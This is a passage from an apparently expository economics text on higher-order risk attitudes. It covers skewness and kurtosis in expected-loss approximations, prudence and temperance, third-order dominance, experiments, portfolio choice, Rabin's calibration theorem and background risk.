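E[v(Y)] ≈ ½v″(0)σ² + v‴(0)m₃/6 + v⁗(0)m₄/24

Here m₃ = E[Y³] and m₄ = E[Y⁴] are the third and fourth central moments. Cubing preserves sign, so m₃ is positive when the large losses outweigh the large gains. Fourth powers are never negative, and they grow so fast that a few extreme outcomes can account for most of m₄. For a normal risk, the skewness m₃/σ³ is 0 and the kurtosis m₄/σ⁴ is 3. Skewness changes sign when it is computed from payoffs instead of losses, so a long tail of losses gives positive skewness here but negative skewness in most of finance.

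| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Third central moment | 2.67 | 0 |
| Fourth central moment | 8.11 | 1 |
| Expected loss, second order | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expected loss, third order | 0.944 | 0.500 |
| Expected loss, fourth order | 1.282 | 0.542 |
| Exact expected loss | 1.653 | 0.543 |

The fourth-order approximation is almost exact for B but still 22% too low for A, which needs terms up to the eighth order to come within 1%. If both risks are scaled down to a tenth of their size, the variance term shrinks by a factor of 100, the third-order term by 1,000 and the fourth-order term by 10,000. The exact expected losses are then 0.00548 for A and 0.00500 for B. The third-order approximation for A is 0.00544, so adding the third-order term to the variance term removes most of the error.

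### What lopsidedness costs in money

Dividing by v′(0) turns the third-order approximation into a premium:

π ≈ ½(v″(0)/v′(0))σ² + (v‴(0)/v′(0))m₃/6

The new ratio, v‴(0)/v′(0), equals u‴(w)/u′(w). Keenan and Snow (2023) use it at the third order as the Arrow-Pratt measure is used at the second, and attribute it to David Crainich and Louis Eeckhoudt, who introduced it in 2008. Szpiro's *Risk Aversion in the Not-So-Small* had already proposed a two-parameter measure that includes the third derivative, for amounts that are not very small.

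The two people in the earlier example have the same absolute risk aversion at their wealth of 100,000 ducats, but u‴/u′ is 2/w² for the one with logarithmic utility and 1/w² for the one with exponential utility. The table adds the third-order approximation of their premiums for two risks: a 10% chance of losing 90,000 ducats with a 90% chance of gaining 10,000, and the mirror image, a 10% chance of gaining 90,000 with a 90% chance of losing 10,000.

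| | Rare loss of 90,000 | Rare gain of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Second order, both people | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Third order, logarithmic utility | 6,900 | 2,100 |
| True premium, logarithmic utility | 13,453 | 3,017 |
| Third order, exponential utility | 5,700 | 3,300 |
| True premium, exponential utility | 5,856 | 3,470 |

The third-order term moves every approximate premium toward its exact value. It removes nearly all the error for exponential utility, whose absolute risk aversion does not change with wealth. The approximation is less accurate for logarithmic utility because the loss of 90,000 leaves only a tenth of the fortune, and no polynomial with a few terms follows the utility curve well there.

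At the fourth order, the premium needs one more correction, because the curvature of v also affects how a sure loss of π hurts. For v(y) = exp(cy) − 1 the result is

π ≈ ½cσ² + c²m₃/6 + c³(m₄ − 3σ⁴)/24

A normal risk has m₄ = 3σ⁴, so its last term is zero, as it should be, because the first term alone is exact for that risk. Fat tails raise the premium only to the extent that m₄ exceeds 3σ⁴.

### Downside risk aversion

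The sign of v‴ has a meaning that does not depend on the expansion. Suppose a person will have either 1 ducat or 2, with equal chance, and in one of the two cases must also win or lose 1 ducat on a fair toss. With the toss in the poorer case, the final wealth is 0 with probability one quarter and 2 with probability three quarters. With the toss in the richer case, it is 1 with probability three quarters and 3 with probability one quarter. Both arrangements have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. According to Ebert's *Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences* (2010), James Mao presented this pair in 1970, and it motivated the definition of downside risk aversion.

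In 1980, Carmen Menezes, Charles Geiss and John Tressler defined an increase in downside risk as a shift of dispersion from high levels of wealth to low ones that leaves the mean and variance unchanged. *Direction and Intensity of Risk Preference at the Third Order* explains that a person dislikes every such shift exactly when u‴ is positive, which is the same as v‴ being positive.

Jensen's inequality shows why. Let Z be a zero-mean risk, and let h(x) be the extra harm that Z causes to someone who has already lost x:

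h(x) = E[v(x + Z)] − v(x)

Its slope is E[v′(x + Z)] − v′(x). If v‴ is positive, v′ is convex, so this slope is non-negative by Jensen's inequality. The same toss then hurts more after a larger loss, so the person would rather face it in the richer case.

Arrow's hypothesis that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth implies a positive third derivative of utility. Differentiating A = −u″/u′ gives u‴/u′ = A² − A′, which is positive whenever A is positive and does not rise. The converse is false, because u‴ can be positive while A rises slowly. Quadratic utility has a third derivative of zero, so a person with quadratic utility is indifferent between the two arrangements in Mao's pair.

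### Prudence and temperance

Hayne Leland in 1968 and Agnar Sandmo in 1970 had found the same condition while studying how uncertain future income affects saving. Miles Kimball named the property prudence in 1990. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility receives 100 ducats this year and 100 next year, can save without interest, and values both years equally. With no risk, the best plan is to save nothing. If a fair coin toss will either add 50 ducats to next year's income or subtract 50 from it, an extra ducat next year adds more utility on average than it would without the risk, because marginal utility is convex and so rises more after a loss of 50 than it falls after a gain of 50. The best plan is then to save about 11.2 ducats.

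Kimball measured the strength of this motive by P = −u‴/u″, which equals v‴/v″. Repeating the derivation of the risk premium with marginal utility in place of utility shows that a small risk affects saving like a sure loss of about ½Pσ². For logarithmic utility P is 2/w, so the toss for 50 ducats affects saving like a sure loss of 25 ducats, though the same person would pay only 13.4 to avoid the toss. A person with quadratic utility also dislikes the toss but doesn't save more because of it.

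Saving decisions depend on much besides risk, and derivatives of u are hard to observe. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in Its Proper Place*, replaced both with choices between simple lotteries. A coin decides between two equally likely states, and the person has to place two harms in them, a sure loss of k and a zero-mean risk Z. A prudent person always prefers to have one harm in each state. The alternative is to suffer both in one state and neither in the other. The difference in expected loss between bundling the harms and separating them is

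½(h(k) − h(0))

This is non-negative for every k and Z exactly when v‴ is never negative, so the lottery definition is equivalent to the derivative condition under expected utility. If v‴ were negative somewhere, choosing a small enough k and Z around that point would make the expression negative.

Temperance is defined by the same construction, with a second, independent zero-mean risk Z₂ in place of the sure loss. A temperate person prefers to face one risk in each state. Putting both in the same state is worse by ½(E[h(Z₂)] − h(0)). By Jensen's inequality, this difference is non-negative when h is convex, which holds when v⁗ is never negative. Kimball had introduced the term for people who respond to an unavoidable risk by reducing their exposure to another.

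Two tosses for 1 ducat illustrate what temperance means for the tails. Separating them always gives a gain or loss of 1 ducat, which is risk B. Bundling them gives a loss of 2 with probability one eighth, a gain of 2 with probability one eighth, and no change otherwise. Both arrangements have a variance of 1 and a third moment of zero, but the fourth moment is 1 when the tosses are separate and 4 when they are bundled. For the person with v(y) = exp(y) − 1, the expected loss is 0.543 when they are separate and 0.691 when they are bundled.

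The lotteries also apply to people who do not maximise expected utility, because the definitions do not use a utility function. But the definitions require a person to prefer the separate arrangement at every level of wealth and for every size of harm.

### Third-order stochastic dominance

Second-order stochastic dominance does not rank A against B. A person who minds only losses above 0 has an expected loss of 0.3 from A and 0.5 from B, while one who minds only losses above 1 has 0.2 from A and none from B. Both loss functions have kinks where the slope v′ jumps, so v′ is not convex. Third-order stochastic dominance excludes such loss functions. Under it, Y is worse than X when E[v(Y)] is at least E[v(X)] for every increasing convex v whose slope is also convex (v‴ ≥ 0 if v is smooth).

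The test resembles the threshold test for the second order. If all outcomes lie between a and b, one more integration by parts gives

v(y) = v(a) + v′(a)(y − a) + ½v″(a)(y − a)² + ½∫ₐᵇ v‴(t) max(y − t, 0)² dt

Every coefficient is non-negative for people in the smaller class, so Y is worse than X exactly when Y's average squared excess, E[max(Y − t, 0)²], is at least as high as X's at every threshold t.

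| Threshold t | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared excess of A | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average squared excess of B | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A's figure is at least as high as B's at every threshold, including those between the columns. Everyone with a non-negative v‴ therefore finds A worse, including those with logarithmic, power or exponential utility, and the ranking holds at every scale.

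Steinar Ekern called the change from B to A an increase in third-degree risk. As Liu and Neilson (2017) explain in *Alternative Approaches to Comparative nth-Degree Risk Aversion*, Ekern's increase in nth-degree risk keeps the first n − 1 moments fixed and is worse for everyone whose utility function u has an nth derivative of sign (−1)ⁿ⁺¹. A second-degree increase is a mean-preserving spread, and a third-degree increase is Menezes, Geiss and Tressler's downside shift. A sure outcome can undergo a spread but not a third-degree increase, because any risk would raise its variance above zero.

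Third-order dominance is still a partial ordering. It does not rank B against the earlier 8% chance of losing 3 ducats, because the two people who disagreed about that pair both have a positive v‴.

### Why more moments do not restore a ranking

If two risks have equal means and variances and Y is worse to the third order, Y has at least as high a third moment. Setting v(y) = y³ in the expansion gives

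m₃(Y) − m₃(X) = 3 ∫ (E[max(Y − t, 0)²] − E[max(X − t, 0)²]) dt

The third moment measures an area between two curves, as the variance does one order lower. A higher third moment does not establish dominance, for the same reason that a lower variance does not.

Risks with only two outcomes are an exception. In *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation*, Chiu (2010) found a condition under which a person's preferences over a set of risks depend only on the mean, variance and third moment, and proved that all two-outcome risks satisfy it. A and B have two outcomes each, so comparing their third moments would have been enough.

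The comparison can fail with as few as three outcomes. Risk C loses 4 ducats with probability 1/32, gains 4 with probability 1/32, and otherwise leaves wealth unchanged. Risk D loses 1.5 ducats with probability 0.4 and otherwise gains 0.9.

| | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0 | 0.06 |
| Variance | 1 | 1.38 |
| Third central moment | 0 | 0.66 |
| Expected loss, v(y) = exp(y) − 1 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
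| Sure loss that is equally bad | 0.97 | 0.71 |

This person prefers D to C even though D is worse on the mean, the variance and the third moment, and they dislike all three differences. Adding the fourth moment, which is 16 for C and 2.2 for D, would resolve this case, but similar reversals would occur for other pairs even with all four moments compared. Brockett and Kahane (1992), in *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, proved that such reversals exist for every utility function whose derivatives alternate in sign, that they also occur at all higher moments, and that risks with the same moments can have very different certainty equivalents.

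The reversals can occur even with ordinary-looking distributions. Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, constructed pairs of continuous, single-peaked risks with equal means in which a risk averter prefers the one with higher variance and less favourable skewness. They call the belief that u‴ > 0 implies a preference for skewness "persistent folklore". Baumann (2023) gives further elementary examples in which rankings by skewness and by expected utility disagree.

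Brockett and Garven also object to the phrase "other things being equal" here. They argue that nobody can change one moment of a distribution while holding all the later ones fixed, because equal higher moments imply identical distributions. This is true of bounded risks, whose moments together determine the distribution, but not of some unbounded ones, such as the lognormal, which shares all its moments with other distributions.

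In Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's lotteries, however, prudence does go with a preference for skewness. Ebert showed that the prudent choice always has a higher third moment of wealth, by 3kσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the zero-mean risk Z, and that all its later odd moments are higher too. The fourth moments differ by 2k times the third moment of Z, measured as a gain, which can be positive or negative. A prudent person therefore takes the more favourably skewed lottery whether its tails are fatter or thinner.

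### When the series diverges

Using all the moments at once is no cure either, since an infinite Taylor series may not add up to the right answer. For logarithmic utility the series is

v(y) = −ln(1 − y/w) = y/w + (y/w)²/2 + (y/w)³/3 + …

The terms shrink only if y/w is between −1 and 1. A loss cannot exceed the person's wealth, so only gains larger than w break this condition. Otto Loistl worked out such limits in 1976. According to the summary in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments* (Jondeau and Rockinger, 2006), the series around expected wealth converges for power and logarithmic utility if final wealth is between zero and twice its expected value, and for exponential utility at any final wealth. Jondeau and Rockinger consider the range for power and logarithmic utility wide enough for stocks and bonds held without short sales, but possibly too narrow for options.

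Suppose the player with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 300 and otherwise loses 33⅓. A second player has v(y) = exp(y) − 1 and a one-in-ten chance of gaining 6 ducats and otherwise loses two thirds of a ducat.

| Last term included | Logarithmic utility | Exponential loss function |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Third | −0.39 | −1.56 |
| Fourth | 1.64 | 3.85 |
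| Fifth | −3.22 | −2.63 |
| Sixth | 8.93 | 3.85 |
| Exact | 0.23 | 0.75 |

In the middle column the swings grow without limit. In the right-hand column the series converges, but the second-order value is closer to the truth than any other until the ninth order. The third-order values are negative, although the true value cannot be negative for a zero-mean risk and a convex loss function. Jondeau and Rockinger cite Walter Hlawitschka's examples of convergent approximations that also get worse when a term is added.

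The exponential function fails too for a lognormal loss, which has finite moments of every order but an infinite expected loss under any exponential loss function. If the logarithm of the loss has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the loss is centred by subtracting its mean, the series for v(y) = exp(y) − 1 diverges. Its second-, third- and fourth-order terms are 0.18, 0.064 and 0.049, which suggest a sum of about 0.3 or 0.4, but later terms grow, and the twentieth is about 1,800.

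A Student-t loss with four degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment, so the fourth-order term is infinite at every scale, even for people whose expected loss is finite. Capping the outcomes makes the term finite but not informative. In the earlier example of a Student-t loss capped at 20 ducats, the second-order formula gives a premium of 0.0100 when the true premium is 0.77. If gains have the same cap, the fourth-order term raises the estimate only to about 0.0104. The fourth moment reflects moderately fat tails, such as those from bundling two tosses, but this premium comes from very rare outcomes, to which an exponential gives far more weight than a fourth power does.

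### Experiments on prudence and temperance

The lottery definitions need no utility function, so experimenters can test people directly. In *Exploring Higher-Order Risk Effects*, Deck and Schlesinger (2008) tested 99 business students at the universities of Alabama and Arkansas, and later 24 more. Each student made six choices about prudence and four about temperance. The two lotteries in each task had the same mean and variance, so risk aversion alone could not explain a preference between them. In one prudence task, a student had $10.50, would receive another $9 on one outcome of a coin flip, and had to choose the outcome on which to face a fair gamble for $1. The prudent choice is the outcome with the $9. One randomly drawn choice determined each student's payment, which could reach $105.

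In Deck and Schlesinger's experiment, students made the prudent choice 61% of the time in the prudence tasks and the temperate choice 38% of the time in the temperance tasks. Only 14% were prudent in all six prudence tasks and 6% temperate in all four temperance tasks, while half made the intemperate choice, bundling the two gambles, in at least three of the four. Deck and Schlesinger concluded that there is some evidence for prudence and that people are, if anything, intemperate. Exponential and constant-relative-risk-aversion utility both imply temperance, so the results are evidence against the utility functions economists use most.

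Deck and Schlesinger raise the possibility that the students tried for the largest prize because they could not leave with less money than they brought. This would explain both results, because bundling the gambles and attaching a gamble to the higher payment each give a chance at the top payoff. Expected utility also predicts almost no preference at these stakes. For a person with $20,000 and logarithmic utility, the prudent answer in the task with a fixed $25 and a gamble for $25 is worth about two thousandths of a cent more than the other answer. Choices in such tasks can show a consistent attitude to how harms combine, but they are weak evidence about the third derivative of utility over total wealth.

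Later samples showed more temperance. Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2014), in *Higher order risk attitudes, demographics, and financial decisions*, gave lotteries of the same form to a large, demographically representative sample of Dutch adults and to a group of undergraduates. In both groups, most decisions were risk averse, prudent and temperate. More prudent people saved more, as the theory of precautionary saving predicts, and more temperate people held less risky portfolios.

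*On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences*, which replicates some of Deck and Schlesinger's later tasks and varies how the lotteries appear to subjects, offers a reason why the evidence for prudence is stronger than the evidence for temperance. Some people who like risk prefer to combine good things with good things. They find a fair gamble attractive, so they attach it to the higher payment, which is the prudent choice. They also put two gambles together, which is the intemperate choice. These risk lovers agree with risk averters at the odd orders and disagree at the even ones, so a population containing both groups shows more agreement on prudence than on temperance.

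Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, criticise the usual practice of counting prudent choices, because the count has no known relation to the strength of the preference. They studied 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 in four German schools. For each pupil they measured six certainty equivalents of fifty-fifty lotteries over amounts between 0 and 140 tokens, fitted a smooth utility curve to them, and calculated its derivatives. By this method 70% of the pupils were risk averse and 67% were prudent, and the group as a whole was temperate. Schneider and Sutter note that this agrees with the evidence on adults in Trautmann and van de Kuilen's (2018) review of experiments, *Higher order risk attitudes*.

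Prudence predicted the pupils' self-reported health behaviour, notably compulsive smartphone use, smoking and drinking, while risk aversion did not. Temperance was related to investment and prevention. Schneider and Sutter also found that the common survey question about willingness to take risks captures prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion, which helps explain why it often predicts behaviour better than laboratory measures of risk aversion.

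The shares depend on the method. A simpler formula that uses only three of the certainty equivalents classed 88% of the same pupils as prudent. Six answers give limited information about a third derivative and even less about a fourth. The smoothing that reduces the effect of errors in the answers also flattens the higher derivatives.

### Portfolios chosen on skewness and kurtosis

An investor can add the third and fourth moments of a portfolio's return, weighted by the derivatives of utility, to the mean-variance score. Jondeau and Rockinger tested how much this changes the portfolio. They assumed exponential utility, ruled out short sales and used three sets of returns, each with three assets. For each set, they compared the portfolio that maximises expected utility with those that maximise its second-, third- and fourth-order approximations. The table shows the share of one asset from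 each set when the risk aversion parameter is 10.

| Returns | Asset | Highest expected utility | Two moments | Three moments | Four moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stock indices, weekly | Asia | 11.7% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| US stocks, weekly | Gillette | 18.7% | 25.9% | 22.1% | 20.3% |
| Emerging markets, monthly | Hong Kong | 39.3% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 40.2% |

Statistical tests rejected normality for all nine assets, but the mean and variance were nearly enough for the regional indices. Gillette's returns included very large falls, and the mean-variance rule allocated too much to the stock because it did not account for them. The excess was larger at a risk aversion of 20, where the rule allocated 22.8% to Gillette when the best share was 6.7%. Even the four-moment portfolio held 13.1%.

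Jondeau and Rockinger chose US stocks with markedly non-normal returns, whereas earlier studies that favoured the mean-variance rule had picked theirs at random. They also excluded a safe asset. In early experiments that included one, they found almost no difference between the methods. The expansion suggests that this is because a safe asset can shrink the third-order term relative to the variance term. For exponential utility with risk aversion c, the ratio of the third-order term to the variance term is cσ times the skewness, divided by 3. For an investor with c = 10 who holds only Gillette, with its weekly standard deviation of 4.2% and loss skewness of 1.35, this ratio is 19%. An investor who can hold a safe asset chooses a position with cσ close to the Sharpe ratio. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is about 0.07 a week, which reduces the third-order term to 3% of the variance term.

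The moments are also hard to estimate. From 1,568 weeks of data, the standard error of Gillette's skewness was 0.93, more than two thirds of the estimate. The standard error of its kurtosis was 10.5, compared with an estimated excess kurtosis of 16.9. A handful of bad weeks determines such figures. Jondeau and Rockinger also calculated the moments from the same returns they used to compare the portfolios.

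A larger portfolio needs many more of these estimates, because it has a third moment for every combination of three assets and a fourth for every combination of four. For 100 assets there are 5,050 distinct variances and covariances, 171,700 third moments and 4,421,275 fourth moments. The optimisation problem is also no longer convex, so a search can stop at a portfolio that is only locally best. Palomar (2025), in *High-Order Portfolios*, reports that using third and fourth moments to choose portfolios has only recently become practical for hundreds or thousands of assets, although the idea is more than half a century old.

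The benefit of using higher moments depends on what else the investor can buy. Gan (2013) estimated this benefit using a skewed version of the normal distribution and found it negligible for investors with a broad choice of assets and realistic margin requirements, which limit how much they can borrow.

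## Do people treat small risks as the expansion predicts?

The expansion predicts that a person will pay about half their absolute risk aversion, A, times the variance to avoid a small fair risk, so halving the stakes should divide this premium by four. Someone with 100,000 dollars and logarithmic utility, whose A is 0.00001, should pay about 5 dollars to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose 1,000 dollars, 5 cents to avoid one for 100 dollars, and 0.05 cents to avoid one for 10 dollars.

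A person with wealth of about 100,000 dollars and relative risk aversion of about 1 should accept almost any modest bet with a positive mean gain. An even chance to lose 100 dollars or gain 110 has a mean gain of 5 dollars, and the risk costs this person about 5.5 cents. To refuse the bet, the person would need an absolute risk aversion A of about 0.0009, which is a relative risk aversion of about 90. Refusing an even chance to lose 10 dollars or gain 11 would require an A ten times higher.

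In his lecture notes *14.13 Economics and Psychology (Lecture 5)*, Gabaix (2003) compares refusals of small bets with choices about large sums. Most people value an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000 dollars at between 60,000 and 75,000 dollars, from which he infers a relative risk aversion between 1 and 10. For someone with 100,000 dollars of wealth, refusing an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11 requires a relative risk aversion of about 900.

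Many people refuse small favorable bets. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite a survey of a US bank's clients in which 71% refused an even chance to lose 500 dollars or gain 550. The clients' median wealth exceeded 10 million dollars. For someone with 10 million dollars and constant relative risk aversion, refusing this bet implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 1,800. The bet was hypothetical, so the clients lost nothing by refusing.

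### A kink at the present level of wealth

The prediction assumes that the loss function v is smooth at zero. Suppose instead that

v(y) = y + c·max(y, 0)

A gain then counts at face value, and each dollar lost counts as 1 + c dollars. For a risk Y with zero mean, the first term averages to zero, so

E[v(Y)] = c·E[max(Y, 0)] = ½c·E|Y|

The second equality holds because a zero-mean risk has equal expected gains and losses, so each is half of the mean absolute deviation E|Y|. E|Y| grows in proportion to the size of the risk, whereas variance grows with its square.

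A sure loss of π lowers utility by (1 + c)π, so the premium is c/(1 + c) times E[max(Y, 0)]. For c = 1, the premium for a fair coin toss is a quarter of the stake.

| Fair toss for | Premium, logarithmic utility and 100,000 dollars | Premium, kink with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 5.00 | 250 |
| 100 dollars | 0.05 | 25 |
| 10 dollars | 0.0005 | 2.50 |

Gabaix's figure for the same kink is a third of the stake, because he asks how much the toss must gain on average before the person accepts it. A sure loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, so the person would give up less to avoid the toss than they would demand to accept it.

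Segal and Spivak (1990) named the two patterns in *First order versus second order risk aversion*. When a zero-mean risk is multiplied by t and t shrinks to zero, the premium shrinks in proportion to t under first-order risk aversion and to t² under second-order risk aversion. A curved v with a kink, such as v(y) = y + ½Ay² + c·max(y, 0), combines both effects. A fair toss for s raises the expected value of v by ½As² from the curve and ½cs from the kink, so the kink adds more whenever s is below c/A. With A = 0.00001, even a slight kink of c = 0.1 adds more than the curve for every toss below 10,000 dollars.

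Variance can then rank risks wrongly however small they are. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 4 dollars, with a gain of 44 cents otherwise, has a variance of 1.78, while a fair toss for 1 dollar has a variance of 1. The person with c = 1 would pay 20 cents to avoid the rare loss and 25 cents to avoid the toss, and would still prefer the rare loss if both were a thousandth of the size. This person is risk averse in the full sense, since v is increasing and convex, and respects second-order stochastic dominance, but the preferences are not smooth.

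A kink also changes how people invest. Arrow's investor, who has smooth utility, buys some of any asset with a positive average gain. An investor with kinked utility buys none unless the average gain exceeds c times the average loss, E[max(−X, 0)], where X is the gain. For a normal excess return with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 20% a year, the average loss is 5.3%, so an investor with c = 1 buys. Over a single month, the mean is 0.5% and the average loss is 2.1%, so the same investor buys nothing when looking one month ahead. In 1995, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered an explanation of this kind for why stocks have earned so much more than bonds.

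A kinked utility function of final wealth cannot produce this behaviour at every level of wealth. A concave function has at most countably many kinks, so a person at a kink who becomes a dollar richer is usually no longer at one. The kink has to move when the person's wealth changes, as in the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), where people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (Segal and Spivak, 1996) extended the link between kinks and first-order risk aversion to preferences outside expected utility. Near any given distribution, a smooth preference behaves like expected utility with a "local" utility function, and first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a certain kind of non-differentiability in some of these functions.

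### Rabin's calibration theorem

A smooth utility function with a very high A would also explain the refusals. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that such a function has absurd consequences for larger bets. The version of his argument below considers a person who has a concave utility function of final wealth and who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance to lose 100 dollars or gain 110. It uses no derivatives, so it also covers kinked functions.

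Divide the wealth above the person's present level into steps of 110 dollars, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the utility that each step adds. Someone who refuses the bet at the top of a step gets less utility from the next 110 dollars than from the last 100. Because utility is concave, the last 100 dollars of a step provide at most 100/110 of that step's utility. Therefore

Gₖ₊₁ < (10/11)·Gₖ

Each 110-dollar step is worth at least 9% less than the one below it. After 100 steps, when the person is 11,000 dollars richer, another 110 dollars add less than a ten-thousandth of G₁.

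All the steps above the present level are together worth less than G₁(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), which is 11G₁. By the same inequality, each step below the present level is worth at least 10% more than the one above it. The first eight steps down, a loss of 880 dollars, are together worth more than G₁(1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸), which is more than 12.5G₁. The person therefore refuses an even chance to lose 880 dollars or gain any sum, however large.

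Rabin's own tables include the result for a loss of 1,000 dollars. His theorem also covers people who refuse the small bet only below some level of wealth. If someone refuses it whenever they have less than 300,000 dollars, then at 290,000 they also refuse an even chance to lose 2,000 or gain 12 million. As their wealth rises from 290,000 to 300,000 dollars, the value of an extra dollar falls to less than a five-thousandth of what it was. Even if it never falls further, a gain of 12 million dollars is worth too little to offset an equally likely loss of 2,000.

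In a companion essay, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin argued that economists knew Arrow's limit result but underestimated the range of stakes it covers. The theory predicts near risk neutrality for stakes of 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars or more, so the curvature of utility over wealth does not plausibly explain caution at that scale.

### Income instead of final wealth

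Rabin's argument places bets at different levels of wealth on a single utility curve. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, objected that expected utility requires only that preferences be linear in probabilities, and leaves open whether utility depends on final wealth or on income, meaning the gain or loss itself. If it depends on income, Rabin's theorem does not apply, because refusing the bet at every level of wealth is the same choice at the same point on the curve each time.

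They gave an example of a utility function whose slope falls smoothly between a loss of 100 dollars and a gain of 100 and is constant outside that range. For an income x within the range, utility is √(200 + x) − √200. A person with this utility function refuses an even chance to lose 100 or gain 110, but accepts an even chance to lose 1,000 or gain 1,700, and one to lose 10,000 or gain 17,300. For large stakes, the gain needs to be only about 1.7 times the loss.

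The example still assumes expected utility and a smooth utility function, so the second-order approximation works, with an A of 0.0025 at every wealth level. The same person accepts an even chance to lose 10 or gain 11, because refusing it would require an A of about 0.009. Someone with a more sharply curved smooth function would refuse that bet but accept a small enough version of it, while refusing it at every scale requires a kink in the function.

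Cox and Sadiraj point out that if utility depends only on income, the amount a person puts into a risky asset does not change with their wealth. They consider this implausible and note that prospect theory has the same implication. They propose a utility function with wealth and income as separate arguments, which allows wealth to matter without adding it to income.

The theorem's premise is also open to doubt, because it concerns one person's choices over a wide range of wealth, and experimenters usually observe each person at only one level. If someone refuses the bet only when short of cash, it doesn't follow that they would make absurd choices about millions. The survey of wealthy bank clients weakens this objection, since it found widespread refusal among people who were far from short of cash.

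### Risks that people already carry

Most people's wealth is already uncertain when they consider a bet. Mu and colleagues proved that with enough independent background risk, accepting a favourable bet first-order stochastically dominates declining it. Everyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, including people with kinked preferences.

The proof is short for an even chance to lose 100 dollars or gain 110. Let W be the person's uncertain wealth without the bet, and let a be any level of wealth. Losing can push the person below a only if W is within 100 dollars above a, and winning can lift them above a only if W is within 110 dollars below a. Losing and winning are equally likely, so the bet lowers the chance of ending below a if W is more likely to be in the 110 dollars below a than in the 100 dollars above it.

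This holds at every a if the density of W rises slowly enough. Suppose that the density never grows faster than exponentially at a rate of 1/S per dollar. Comparing the two intervals then gives the condition

½exp(100/S) + ½exp(−110/S) ≤ 1

A person with exponential utility and A = 1/S who faces the bet on its own accepts it under exactly this condition, which holds when S is at least 1,101 dollars. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, meets this requirement when its standard deviation is at least 1,557 dollars.

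| Even chance to | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, mean 100,000 and wealth never below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose 10 or gain 11 | 156 | 200 | 3,319 |
| lose 100 or gain 110 | 1,557 | 1,997 | 10,498 |
| lose 500 or gain 550 | 7,785 | 9,984 | 23,526 |

The table gives the standard deviation of background wealth, in dollars, that is enough to make each bet dominant. Someone with 100,000 dollars in a US stock index fund faces a standard deviation of about 1,000 dollars over a day and 15,000 over a year. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets either violate first-order dominance or judge the bet apart from their other risks, a habit economists call narrow framing. Loss aversion is therefore not enough to explain these refusals without narrow framing.

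Background risk smooths out a kink. If the person with c = 1 also bears a normal background risk W with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, the harm from a further loss x becomes E[v(x + W)], which is smooth in x. Its slope at zero is 1.5, and its second derivative there is the density of W at zero, or 0.0004. Their ratio, 0.00027, replaces A, so the premium for a fair toss for 100 dollars is about 1.33 dollars instead of 25. The premium again shrinks with the square of the stake, and variance is again the right measure for small bets.

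The claim that everyone should accept the bet is less convincing for people with exponential utility than for people whose losses have a floor. With exponential utility, an independent background risk multiplies the expected value of exp(−A × wealth) by the same factor whether the person bets or not, so if that factor is finite, the risk never changes a refusal. Someone with an A of 0.001 refuses a bet to lose 100 or gain 110. The theorem covers this person only because a Laplace risk with an S of 1,101 makes the factor infinite, which makes betting and not betting both infinitely bad.

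Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if two risks have equal means and different variances, adding some independent noise to both makes the one with the lower variance better for every risk-averse person. The noise needs thick tails, though it can be almost entirely normal. They made an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 12 dominant with noise that is normal 99% of the time and has a total standard deviation of 3,525 dollars. The noise is designed for a particular pair of risks, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary background risk makes variance a reliable way to rank risks.

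### When people weight probabilities

First-order risk aversion can also arise without any kink in utility, if people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. In the rank-dependent theory that John Quiggin proposed in 1982, a person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and applies a weighting function h to the cumulative probabilities. The value of a risk is then

∫ u(x) dh(F(x))

where F(x) is the probability of ending with x or less. If h(p) = p, this is expected utility. If h is concave, the worst outcomes get extra weight. Yaari's dual theory is the case in which u is a straight line.

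Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2018), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, found the quantity that corresponds to variance in this theory. They call it the maxiance: the expected value of the better of two independent draws of the risk, less its mean. For a fair toss for 100 dollars, at least one of two draws wins three times in four, so the better draw averages 50 dollars, and so does the maxiance. For any risk with two independent copies Y₁ and Y₂,

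maxiance = ½E|Y₁ − Y₂| and variance = ½E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²]

The maxiance therefore grows in proportion to the size of the risk. Changing the sign of every outcome does not change it, so the risk can be written as either gains or losses.

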